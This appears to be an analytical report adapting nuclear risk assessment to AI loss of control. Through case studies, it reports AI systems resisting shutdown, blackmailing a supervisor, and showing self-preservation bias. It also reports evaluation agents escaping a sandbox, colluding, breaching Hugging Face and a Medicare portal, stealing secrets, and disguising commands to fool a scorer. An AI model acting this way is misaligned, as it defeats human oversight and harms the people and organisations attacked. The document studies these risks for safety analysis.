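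People can also suffer mass harm while control is intact. A terrorist might use an obedient model to help design a pathogen, and the developer could switch the model off at any time but would not know to do so. Or thousands of hospitals might rely on one model that starts recommending the wrong dose of a common drug. Even if the developer withdrew it within an hour, patients could already have died. The *International AI Safety Report* lists malicious use and single points of failure as ways AI could cause a catastrophe without a loss of control. A count of losses of control would omit both disasters, regardless of the death toll.

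### An event tree with three starting points

The formula adapted from LERF covers only losses of control that begin with a misaligned deployment. The tree below adds two other starting points. All its numbers are invented.

| Starting event | Frequency a year | Chance that irrecoverable loss follows | Irrecoverable losses a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned deployment | 1 in 100 | 5% | 5 in 10,000 |
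| Breakout during training or testing | 1 in 500 | 10% | 2 in 10,000 |
| Serious malfunction or overdependence, without misalignment | 3 in 100 | 1% | 3 in 10,000 |
| Total | | | 10 in 10,000 |

The total is one loss in 1,000 years. A measure that started at misaligned deployment would count only half of that, one loss in 2,000 years. If it started at any deployment, misaligned or not, it would still miss the 2 losses in 10,000 years from training and testing.

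The missing rows can also make a safety improvement look better than it is. If stricter testing before release cut misaligned deployments by 90%, the narrow measure would also fall by 90%, from 5 to 0.5 in 10,000, but the full total would fall only from 10 to 5.5. If the extra testing also gave models more opportunities to break out, and so doubled the losses before release, the total would be 7.5.

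Each accident should appear in only one row. If a misaligned model escapes during training and criminals later use it, the loss belongs under training, because control failed then. Harm that occurs without loss of control has no row here, so an analyst estimating all the harm from AI would need a separate tree for that harm.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) recommends estimating new and rare events in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of precise probabilities. If each row's result could be three times higher or lower, a band about one order of magnitude wide, the total could be anywhere from about 3 to 30 in 10,000, and the narrow measure could miss anywhere from 10% to 90% of it. The estimate of one half is therefore unreliable, but an analyst would need evidence before assuming that the missing share is small.

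Some of that evidence could come from estimating how likely each promising control strategy is to succeed, as *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends. This would help estimate the chances of loss in the table, but it would not help with starting events that nobody has thought of. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that traditional PRA assumes analysts can identify most failure modes in advance, which is a poor assumption for AI systems that work in open-ended environments.

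### From permanent loss to mass harm

Carlsmith treats catastrophe as almost certain once humanity has permanently lost power to AI. He reached an overall risk of about 5% by 2070 by multiplying six probabilities, each conditional on the ones before it.

| Step in Carlsmith's argument | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build AI systems that plan, understand their strategic situation and have advanced capabilities | 65% |
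| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that do not seek power in misaligned ways are much harder to build than superficially useful ones that do | 40% |
| People deploy misaligned systems, which then do great damage | 65% |
| The human response fails, and the systems permanently disempower humanity | 40% |
| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The case for a figure as high as 95% is that people who have permanently lost their influence can no longer protect anything they value, even if they survive. Carlsmith calls the numbers "subjective, unstable".

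The probability is lower if harm means deaths. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AIs seized effectively all power, about half of all people would die on average, with a 25% chance of extinction. He says the AIs' industrial expansion could kill people as a by-product. But keeping people alive would probably take less than a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually reach, so even a slight preference for human survival might be enough. He puts the chance that the AIs would have some such motive at about 85%, but a reader who commented on the notes put it at no more than 10–15%.

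In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin expects either relatively few deaths or extinction. He thinks people would fight back, so they would be unlikely to die passively as industry expanded around them. The average number of deaths doesn't show how likely extinction is. The average would be the same if half of humanity died in every takeover as if everyone died in half of takeovers and no one died in the rest, but the chance of extinction would be zero in the first case and 50% in the second.

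A permanent loss of control may also do little harm. The *International AI Safety Report* compares it to computer viruses, which have spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet. An escaped model might be too weak to do much except copy itself, or it might only play chess. Even a capable system might be able to do little without money, machines or useful passwords.

For extinction, Sienicki and Sienicki argue that evidence for one step is not evidence for the whole sequence. The effects would have to spread widely, people's attempts to intervene would have to fail, and a population scattered across the world would have to be unable to survive or adapt. If a sequence had five such steps, each with a 50% chance given the ones before it, the chance of completing it would be about 3%. At 90% per step, it would be about 59%. Such a calculation can understate the risk, because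 other routes may lead to the same outcome.

It is harder to argue that a weak AI system is safe if nobody can ever remove it, because over decades it could acquire better tools or someone could improve it. If the chance of mass harm were 1% a year, the chance of it happening within 50 years would be about 40%. An estimate of the chance of harm after a loss of control therefore needs to specify a time period.

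The two sides disagree partly because they start from different events. Carlsmith's 95% and Greenblatt's estimates apply after AIs have taken power from humanity, while the comparison with viruses requires only that nobody can get rid of the system. Irrecoverable loss of control covers both events. Carlsmith's figures imply a 38% chance of existential catastrophe (40% × 95%) for systems that have done great damage but not yet taken over. The chance would be close to zero for a chess program that nobody can delete.

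### What a surrogate for harm would need

The frequency of irrecoverable loss can stand in for the risk of mass harm only if the chance of harm after a loss is roughly the same across AI systems. LERF comes closer to meeting the equivalent condition for reactors because large light-water reactors behave similarly when they fail, although its guideline is based on results from a single plant. Ferrante (2026), of the Electric Power Research Institute, writes that CDF and LERF "work well" for today's light-water reactors.

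AI systems vary far more in how likely they are to cause mass harm after a loss of control. Suppose two developers each lose control of a system once in 1,000 years on average. One makes small models that have a 0.1% chance of causing mass harm after a loss, and the other makes highly capable models with a 50% chance. The second developer's models would cause mass harm 500 times as often, even though both developers lose control equally often.

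An analyst could deal with this by grouping systems with similar capabilities and access:

frequency of mass harm = Σₖ (frequency of irrecoverable loss in group k) × (probability of mass harm, given a loss in group k)

Suppose small models account for 9 of the 10 losses per 10,000 years in the event tree, and highly capable models account for the other one. With the same probabilities of harm, mass harm would occur about once in 20,000 years. The capable models would account for 10% of the losses but 98% of the harm, so the frequency of loss among those models alone would be a much better surrogate than the frequency of all losses.

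Nobody has the data to calculate the probabilities of harm. Researchers cannot safely observe a real loss of control, so *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) uses contained simulations instead. In some of these, models pursue hidden goals or work together to get around a restriction. The simulations can test whether early warning signs predict control failures, but they cannot test how much harm a system would do after permanently escaping control.

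Analysts would therefore have to rely on expert judgement, which varies widely. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* compiles estimates from researchers who reviewed Carlsmith's argument. Their median for the whole chain was 9.15%, and in a distribution fitted to their answers, about one expert in ten is above 17%. Two experts may give answers as far apart as 15% and 80% for the same step. If they disagreed by that much about the chance of harm after a loss of control, their estimates of how often mass harm occurs would differ about fivefold. This is much smaller than the 500-fold difference between the two developers, so grouping systems by capability could improve the measure even if the experts never agreed.

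## Being unable to shut a system down and being unwilling to

Suppose a power company discovers that the AI system balancing its grid has hidden aims, and a year later the system is still running. This might be because an engineer tried every way of stopping it and none worked, or because she had a working switch but the directors wouldn't let her use it for fear of a blackout.

The first company is unable to stop its system, because every available stop action would fail. The second is unwilling, because at least one action would work but nobody with the authority to order it does so. The function V, used earlier to define irrecoverable loss, covers only inability. It gives the probability that the best response would succeed, whether or not anyone would choose that response. A second function can describe what people would actually do:

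W(x, T) = the probability that people will in fact restore correctability within time T, starting from situation x

W can never be higher than V. W is close to zero in both companies, but V is close to zero in the first and close to 1 in the second. No published definition of loss of control appears to separate the two quantities in this way.

### Whether a risk measure should count both

A system that nobody stops does the same harm whether people were unable or unwilling to stop it, which is an argument for counting both cases. Nuclear analysts already do something similar. In the earlier reactor example, the crew failed to restore cooling one time in ten, and the analyst would count the core damage whether the crew could not reach a valve or decided to wait.

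Some refusals to shut a system down are reasonable choices. A city that votes to keep an AI traffic system after hearing about its faults has not lost control of it. Inability and unwillingness also need different remedies, since a better off switch doesn't help if a company's directors refuse to use the one they have.

An analyst can deal with this by following each refusal until it ends. Some end when people decide to stop the system, and others last until the stop action no longer works. The earlier event tree had one misaligned deployment every 100 years, of which 5% led to irrecoverable loss. That 5% might break down like this, again with invented numbers:

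| What happens after a misaligned deployment | Share of deployments | Cases in 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Every stop action fails from the start | 2% | 2 |
| A stop action would work, but people refuse to use it until it no longer does | 3% | 3 |
| People refuse at first, then stop the system in time | 2% | 2 |
| People stop the system without refusing | 93% | 93 |

In this example, counting only systems that nobody could ever have stopped gives 2 losses in 10,000 years, and adding every refusal to shut a system down gives 7. The definition of irrecoverable loss gives 5, because it includes a refusal only once people can no longer undo it. In 60% of those 5 losses, the switch worked at first, so a developer that only improved its switches would not address most of them.

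### Experiments on models that resist shutdown

Most of the evidence about inability comes from experiments in which a model ignores or obstructs an attempt to stop it. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, treats a 2025 study by Palisade Research as the most comprehensive so far. Palisade gave 13 leading models a list of maths problems, and each model had to run a command to get the next one. Partway through, the model received a message saying that its next request would trigger a shutdown script. Palisade counted the model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems.

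Three of the most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time when they were not instructed to allow it. When the user's prompt told them to allow it, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when it was told to comply even if this interfered with its task. It fell to 2% when the prompt gave shutdown priority over every other instruction.

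Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* gives a very different figure for Grok 4, whose resistance rose from 93% to 97% under the strictest wording. Where Palisade put the instruction probably explains the difference. BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited*, a one-week replication project, notes that Palisade saw more resistance when the instruction was in the system prompt, which holds a model's standing instructions, than in the user's message.

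Google DeepMind's interpretability team argued that ambiguous instructions explained the result, because the models were told both to solve the problems and to allow a shutdown that would prevent them from finishing. The team's *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* describes a similar but stricter test of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which counted anything other than immediately triggering the shutdown as non-compliance.

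| What the instructions told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown | 7% |
| It may receive a shutdown message and must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over the task, with an explanation of how to comply | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace it | 100% |

The model also complied every time the shutdown came after it had finished the task. Its written reasoning often included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. One of the researchers compared this to an escape room in which a voice announces that taking the key will end the game. Under the clarified instructions, o3 and o4-mini complied every time too. In BlueDot's replication, o4-mini resisted in 15 of 100 runs under Palisade's original instructions and in none of 100 under DeepMind's.

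Palisade replied by testing stricter wording, which reduced resistance in most cases but did not eliminate it. According to Live Science, Palisade thinks the most likely explanation is that reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for successful outcomes, teaches some models to put finishing tasks ahead of following instructions. The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to, since neither believes the experiment shows a drive to survive.

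They disagree more about how reassuring the results with clearer prompts are. A commenter on DeepMind's post objected that theorists had predicted systems would avoid shutdown for reasons like finishing a task, and that developers cannot write an instruction against every harmful shortcut in advance. The DeepMind team agreed that its wording was not a general remedy, but saw the results as evidence of a risk of accidents rather than of models pursuing their own aims.

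A perfect score across 1,000 runs shows, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. At that rate, a company that stopped 10,000 agents a day could still have about 30 failures a day.

Thorstad also argues that Palisade's study provides little evidence about whether a model would resist shutdown when its actions were about to cause a catastrophe. He notes that the study covered one task, in which resisting did no significant harm, and that once the models were told to allow shutdown, most of the resistance came from one of the 13.

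### Shutdown tests on newer models

No one appears to have published a repeat of Palisade's exact test on 2026 models, but *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) ran a broader test. It inserted shutdown requests into recordings of agents doing software work and observed how seven models responded. The test used 150 tasks or recorded sessions, with six versions of the request at ten points in each, for a total of 63,000 tests across the seven models.

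A stop message that appears in the middle of a task might come from the operator or from an attacker. In the main test, Biyani and colleagues therefore gave the models a way to verify the operator's digital signature, which an earlier, smaller test had lacked. They also hid false stop requests in files that the models read during their work, where the correct response was to carry on. These are the results for Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks:

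| Model | Did not stop, signature check available | Did not stop, no signature check | Stopped for a false request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

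If a model has no signature check to tell whether a stop request is genuine, its failure to stop could be sensible caution. Fable 5 ignored many genuine requests and almost all false ones, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro usually obeyed both. A developer that trained its models to obey every stop message would make them easier for attackers to switch off.

The signature check did not remove all resistance. Across the seven models, 1.4% of responses in recorded sessions with real developers were non-compliant, and about 60% of those came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. In one test, Kimi K3 verified a request and then postponed the shutdown because "the task fix is complete and unsubmitted". On the two sets of benchmark tasks, most non-compliant models kept working without refusing or asking for a delay, so a monitor that detected only explicit refusals would have missed them.

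These figures do not measure how often people are unable to stop a system, because the researchers blocked the agents' commands and could have closed the program at any time. An operator can ask the model to stop, end the process or cut the power. Suppose the request fails one time in 25, ending the process one time in 1,000 and cutting the power one time in 10,000. If the failures were independent, all three would fail together 4 times in a billion. But if one in 100 of the agents that ignored the request had also disabled the other two, all three would fail together 4 times in 10,000. For a risk assessment, how often the failures occur together therefore matters more than how often a model ignores a request.

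### GPT-4o's removal, return and retirement

The best-documented reversal of a decision to withdraw a model, OpenAI's restoration of GPT-4o, involved no technical resistance. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, until OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and removed it in August 2025. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI restored the model the same month. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI later acknowledged that some users needed more time to move their work and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, after about two weeks' notice.

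OpenAI could remove GPT-4o at any time, and did so twice. The model stayed in the service for most of the 190 days between its replacement as the default and its retirement. If an analyst treated this as a refusal to stop a system, the refusal would have lasted longer than a T of one month but not a T of one year.

The protesters had practical and emotional reasons. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts and found relational attachment, such as treating the model as a companion, in 27% of them. About 6% expressed both attachment and practical dependence. *The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) studied 150 posts from the first 48 hours and found attachment in 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones. Both samples include only people who chose to post about the change, so they don't measure what share of ChatGPT's users objected.

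Naito argues that attachment shortens the period in which a developer or regulator can still intervene. The retirement counts against a strong version of this claim, because attachment delayed the decision by about six months but did not prevent it. OpenAI also kept some control in the meantime. By September 2025, ChatGPT could move a sensitive conversation to another model, regardless of which one the user had selected.

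The case is weaker evidence about dangerous systems. OpenAI had concerns about GPT-4o, and listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements, but it did not treat the older model as an emergency. A company that gives in to customers who want a model it considers inferior might not do so if it thought the model was dangerous.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

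Competition can make a company unwilling to stop even when its customers would not object. Anthropic previously pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for developing more capable models, to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge in Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

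The change matters here because it makes a safety decision depend explicitly on what other companies are doing. It is not a refusal to shut down a system. Anthropic kept its technical means of stopping its models and can still choose to pause. A pause in development would also leave models already in service running.

A reasonable argument for such a condition is that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones may overtake it, and the world may be no safer. But only one developer at a time can have a significant lead over all its competitors, so if every developer adopted the same condition with respect to its closest rival, at most one would have to pause, and in a close race none would.

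Suppose five developers find that their newest models deceive their monitors. Each can switch off its own models and would do so if the others did too, but none will go first. They are unwilling to shut the models down, not unable, but no developer can change that by its decision alone. If each developer independently had an 80% chance of agreeing to a joint halt, all five would agree only 33% of the time. Competing governments would face the same problem, and no higher authority could order them all to stop or check that they had.

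### Dependence on the system

When people are unwilling to shut down an AI system that provides essential services, delay can gradually make them unable to. Gruetzemacher warns that a society that depends on AI for too long may be "unable to collectively decide" to switch it off.

Suppose the power company in the opening example has 400 employees who can balance the grid by hand and needs 200 of them to run it without AI. It stops training new ones, and 10% of those remaining leave each year. The number falls below 200 during the seventh year. Until then, the directors can turn the system off without a long blackout. After that, they can still turn it off, but doing so would cut power to homes and hospitals until the company had trained more people.

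Whether the company is now unable or merely unwilling to shut the system down depends on which actions the analyst permits. If responders may cause a long blackout, the company can still stop the system and its directors are refusing to. If the analyst has ruled out long blackouts, no permitted way to stop it remains. If training takes two years and the system does no serious damage in the meantime, the loss is recoverable with a time limit T of three years but not one month.

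There is little systematic evidence on how often people passively give up control in this way, and Uuk and colleagues leave such cases out of their review.

### Persuasion by the system

An AI system could also keep itself running by influencing the people who decide whether to shut it down. Thorstad describes a 2025 Anthropic experiment in which Claude 4 had access to fictional emails revealing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an extramarital affair. Claude threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. The supervisor could still shut the system down, but the threat gave him a reason not to.

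Unfinished work is a less convincing explanation here than in Palisade's test. Anthropic found that most of the models it tested still used blackmail when they had no explicit goal and when the emails described a replacement with the same priorities. Anthropic suspected a combination of self-preservation, faulty reasoning and distrust of the set-up.

Biased advice would be harder to notice than a threat. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tests for it by giving a model the same performance data in two roles, first as the model in service that a newer one might replace, then as the proposed replacement. The test records a self-preservation bias if the model calls the improvement too small to justify a switch in the first role but large enough in the second. A company that asked its current model whether to replace it could get a confident recommendation that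 depended on the model's role rather than the data.

Evidence on persuasion and self-preservation is still limited, and Uuk and colleagues rate both abilities as only "weakly plausible" because the studies are few or confined to narrow experiments. The usual shutdown tests would not detect successful persuasion. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that manipulated its operator into never requesting a shutdown would score as fully compliant.

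*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional attunement can lead users to oppose its withdrawal. This could happen even if the model never argued for itself and had no aim of staying in service.

### When a refusal becomes permanent

A simple distinction between the two failures is that people who are unwilling to shut a system down can still change their minds, until delay makes them unable to. This fits GPT-4o and, once the analyst has set the acceptable harm and the time limit, the power company. It does not fit a system that controls what everyone with authority learns about it. The off switch might work indefinitely while the chance that anyone would use it stayed close to zero. People would then remain unwilling permanently, without ever becoming unable to shut the system down.

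W also covers the case where people are unwilling to shut a system down. A refusal is permanent if W stays below the probability threshold p however long people have, just as the search for a hidden model's copies levelled off at 22%. W can stay below p because the stop action will fail or because people will never decide to use it, and each cause calls for different evidence.

Rehearsals provide the best evidence about whether the stop action works. If the power company can run the grid without AI for a day each year, it has a working alternative, and any failure to stop the system is a refusal. If it used to pass this test and now fails, the refusal may be turning into inability. If the directors will not allow a rehearsal, it is unknown whether the company can still stop the system, and an analyst should not assume that it can because it once could.

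Past refusals to shut a system down are weaker evidence of a permanent refusal than they seem. Suppose an analyst starts with a 10% belief that a refusal is permanent, and thinks that if it is not, each yearly review has a 25% chance of ending it. The analyst should put the chance that it is permanent at about 32% after five refusals, 66% after ten and 97% after twenty, by which time the finding may be of little use.

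The circumstances of a refusal to shut a system down can be more informative than the number of reviews. Keeping a system running after it has caused serious harm is a worse sign than keeping it running in a year without serious incidents. An analyst could also check whether anyone with authority gets information that does not pass through the system, and whether that person could order a shutdown without the consent of those who profit from it. If a refusal depends on what competitors do, the relevant evidence is whether a joint halt is still possible and whether each side could verify it.

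Naito proposes looking, before and during deployment, for "irreversibility points" at which intervention becomes politically or psychologically infeasible. The suggested signals include sustained daily use, repeated returns after a notice of withdrawal, and surveys of how much users would miss the model. These signals would be useful warnings, but they could mislead. User protests led OpenAI to reverse its removal of GPT-4o in August 2025, but the company still retired the model the following February.

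## How long humans have to respond

A company can lose time because it hasn't noticed a fault in an AI system or because it hesitates to switch the system off. Either delay makes the loss of control permanent if the system gets beyond recovery before anyone acts. Nuclear analysts similarly compare the timing of a release of radioactivity with the time needed to respond when they decide whether the release is "early".

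### What counts as early

The NRC's definition of "early" depends on how long evacuation takes, whereas the Electric Power Research Institute's older definition set a fixed limit of four hours after molten fuel breaks through the reactor vessel.

Suppose a plant has three possible large releases, which would come 3, 6 and 20 hours after the fuel breaks through and have frequencies of 1, 4 and 5 in a million per year, respectively. The order to evacuate goes out as soon as the fuel breaks through. LERF then depends on the rule for which releases count as early.

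| Rule for "early" | Releases that count | LERF, per million years |
|---|---|---|
| Within four hours | 3-hour | 1 |
| Before a 2-hour evacuation ends | None | 0 |
| Before an 8-hour evacuation ends | 3-hour and 6-hour | 5 |
| No evacuation at all | All three | 10 |

The second result is zero and the last is exactly at the NRC's guideline of 1 in 100,000 a year, although both are for the same reactor.

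The assumed protective action also affects which releases count as "large". In *Calculations in Support of a Potential Definition of Large Release*, written for the NRC, Hanson, Davis and Mubayi (1994) modeled simplified releases at a generic site and adjusted their timing and contents until the model predicted one early death on average. They repeated this for no evacuation, an average evacuation, a pessimistic evacuation, and sheltering indoors, and ended up with many candidates for a "large release" but no single definition. Kang and Jae complain in *Determination of Large Early Release Frequency Used in PSA* that the NRC's guide has criteria for decisions that use LERF but no specific criteria for LERF itself. They used a computer model of health effects to tie LERF to early deaths.

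A fixed limit is easier to apply and allows fair comparisons between plants. For AI, a limit based on each developer's response time works better, although the analyst then has to estimate that time. If the analyst counted only systems that become irrecoverable within 24 hours, the measure would leave out systems that need a week to get away, which a developer that takes nine days to notice an escaped agent could lose.

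### A race between two durations

The response window is the time between the first detectable sign of trouble and the point after which recovery fails. In the earlier notation, it closes when V, the chance that the best available response would restore control within the time limit T, falls below the threshold p. The window can open long before anyone notices the sign, because the sign only has to be detectable.

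Humans lose the race if their response takes longer than the window stays open:

probability of irrecoverable loss = P(D + C + A > L)

Here D is the time to detect the problem, C the time to decide what to do, A the time to put the decision into effect, and L the length of the window. This probability, the chance that humans permanently lose the ability to correct the system after a misaligned deployment, is the second factor in the formula adapted from LERF. Nobody appears to have estimated it for AI in this form.

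Suppose L follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 days. This means that the window has about a 10% chance of closing each day, however long it has already been open. For a response that takes R days in total:

P(R > L) = 1 − e^(−R/10)

A 2-day response fails 18% of the time, and a 9-day response fails 59% of the time. If misaligned deployments happened once in 100 years, humans would permanently lose control about once in 550 years with a 2-day response and about once in 170 years with a 9-day response.

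The formula also shows which delay is worth reducing. If the 9 days consist of 7 to detect the problem, 1.5 to decide and half a day to act, halving the time to detect lowers the failure rate from 59% to 42%, while halving the time to act lowers it only to 58%. Responders may never detect some problems. If they missed one in five and dealt with the rest in 2 days, they would fail about 35% of the time, almost twice as often as if they dealt with every problem in 2 days.

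A constant daily chance simplifies the arithmetic but may not be realistic. A system that has to gather money and computers before it becomes hard to remove would be less dangerous on its first day than on its tenth. The table compares three kinds of window, each 10 days long on average.

| Response time | Same chance of closing each day | Chance of closing grows in proportion to time | Always closes on day 10 |
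|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 18% | 3% | 0% |
| 9 days | 59% | 47% | 0% |
| 12 days | 70% | 68% | 100% |

Cutting response time from 9 days to 2 reduces failures by a factor of about 3 if the daily chance of the window closing is constant, and by about 15 if that chance grows with time. The average window length is therefore not sufficient to judge whether a response is fast enough.

The two durations may also affect each other, because a system that resists correction could hide to delay detection, then act faster once it noticed that responders were close to stopping it.

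### The Hugging Face intrusion

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 has a public timeline with many events timed to the minute. The timeline comes mainly from the technical report OpenAI published that August.

OpenAI was using an evaluation called ExploitGym to test how well its models could break into software. The agents worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. OpenAI had disabled some safeguards to measure their full ability. Most of the activity came from a highly persistent research model that OpenAI used only internally, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and agents stuck on those 198 looked for ways to cheat.

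There had been warnings. By May 26, agents had reached the internet through Artifactory, a service that supplied them with software packages, and an internal team noticed some of this activity around then. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, but the on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the run. A week later the agents overloaded Artifactory, and responders discovered that the agents had gained administrator access to it. OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it and resumed the evaluations on July 7.

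Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes OpenAI as having missed warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI acknowledges that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Its incident leaders did not yet understand that agents were using Artifactory to message each other.

Just after midnight UTC on July 8, agents got back onto the internet. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who examined the agents' messages and reasoning for METR, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

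Early on July 11, a Saturday, an agent uploaded a rigged dataset that made a Hugging Face server reveal its passwords and keys. That afternoon an agent ran its first command on Hugging Face's systems. Less than 13 hours later, agents had administrator access to several groups of servers. Over the next day they downloaded private source code and joined the company's internal network.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says an AI-assisted system flagged the compromise by connecting separate security signals. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), which summarizes a later report by the company, several tools had raised signals, but nobody prioritized them highly enough to see the whole attack while it was happening. The last recorded action came at 14:14 UTC on July 13, after the security team had cut network access.

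Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 without knowing whose model was responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI's response began at 12:03 UTC on July 19, when a monitoring tool flagged agents attacking OpenAI's internal systems. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool, and took control of an underlying server. On July 20, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. OpenAI then told Hugging Face that its own agents were the likely source of the attack, and blocked the evaluation. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* covers the public announcement on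 July 21.

Full containment took longer. By July 23, staff had reported that every job using a model from the research model's family was shut down. On July 25, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model. On July 29, it shut down one more version from the same family, which staff had missed because it had little traffic.

### When the clock starts

OpenAI's response looks fast or slow depending on the starting point.

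| Clock starts when | Time until OpenAI began stopping the runs |
|---|---|
| Agents first reach the internet through Artifactory, May 26 | 54 days |
| A monitoring tool first raises an alert, June 27 | 22 days |
| Agents get back onto the internet, July 8 | 12 days |
| A Hugging Face server first discloses its secrets, July 11 | 8.5 days |
| The alert that led to the shutdown, July 19 | 5.5 hours |

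The shortest figure leaves out the time it took to detect the attack. The longest covers earlier agents doing other work, so it better measures how long OpenAI had a security problem than how long it took to stop this attack. The fairest figure for the attack itself is 8.5 days. An analyst must time the response window from the same event, because comparing a response timed from July 19 with a window timed from July 11 would make the response look safer than it was.

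Hugging Face cut off the attack about 2.4 days after the first disclosure of its secrets. It did not know where the attack was coming from, and OpenAI, which controlled the source, did not know about the attack. Either company could have protected Hugging Face's servers, so the faster response, 2.4 days, is the relevant one for the servers. Only OpenAI could stop the agents at their source, which took 8.5 days. In the invented example, where the window averages 10 days, responses that take 2.4 and 8.5 days would fail 21% and 57% of the time, respectively.

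Something other than Hugging Face's defences may have ended the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents' runs ended early on July 12, for reasons they could not determine, and that activity then wound down. They did not assess OpenAI's investigation or its planned fixes, so the dates of OpenAI's response come largely from its own account.

Some agents tried to disguise what they had done. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, an agent made one command look like another, always on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs available to its monitors, and that the agents were mostly trying to fool the automated scorer rather than human reviewers. There is little sign that this deception delayed the response, but agents trying to hide from responders could use similar methods.

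Commercial AI models refused to help Hugging Face's investigators analyse the attack because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to an open-weight model on its own machines and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, which would usually take days.

Both companies have since tried to respond faster. Hugging Face changed its alerts to reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the alert is severe and staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the work. In the invented example, a one-hour response would fail only 0.4% of the time.

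OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. It made this judgement after the event, about an attack it already understands. An alert alone would not have been enough, since staff received one on June 27 and let the run continue.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent found a way around the portal's block on certain information. The government called the impact relatively minor, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records.

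The break-in took place on June 18, or early on June 19 in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events that followed, using documents that the Australian government released on November 23.

| Step | Date in Australia | Time since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's security team has a record of the incident | By August 12 | Up to 54 days |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | September 10 | 83 days |
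| Services Australia's security team sees the email | September 11 | 84 days |
| The prime minister's office learns of it | Nine days after the email | 92 days |

The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, and nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. Services Australia reported the matter to the national cyber security centre on September 15, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*.

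Only some of this delay would affect whether humans could recover control. OpenAI did not need Australia's help to stop its own agent, so waiting 29 or more days before writing would not have made stopping it harder. The delay would have mattered if the agent had left something running on the government's server that only Services Australia could remove, but OpenAI found no sign that the agent had kept any access.

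The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI found the break-in while reviewing past training incidents after the Hugging Face attack. In Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, agrees that the break-in "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. He says the company waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. OpenAI has now told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents involving its agents.

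The average detection delay is probably longer than known cases suggest, because the incidents that take longest to find are the most likely to be missing from the record. An analyst could estimate the missing share by planting harmless test intrusions and counting how many the monitors miss.

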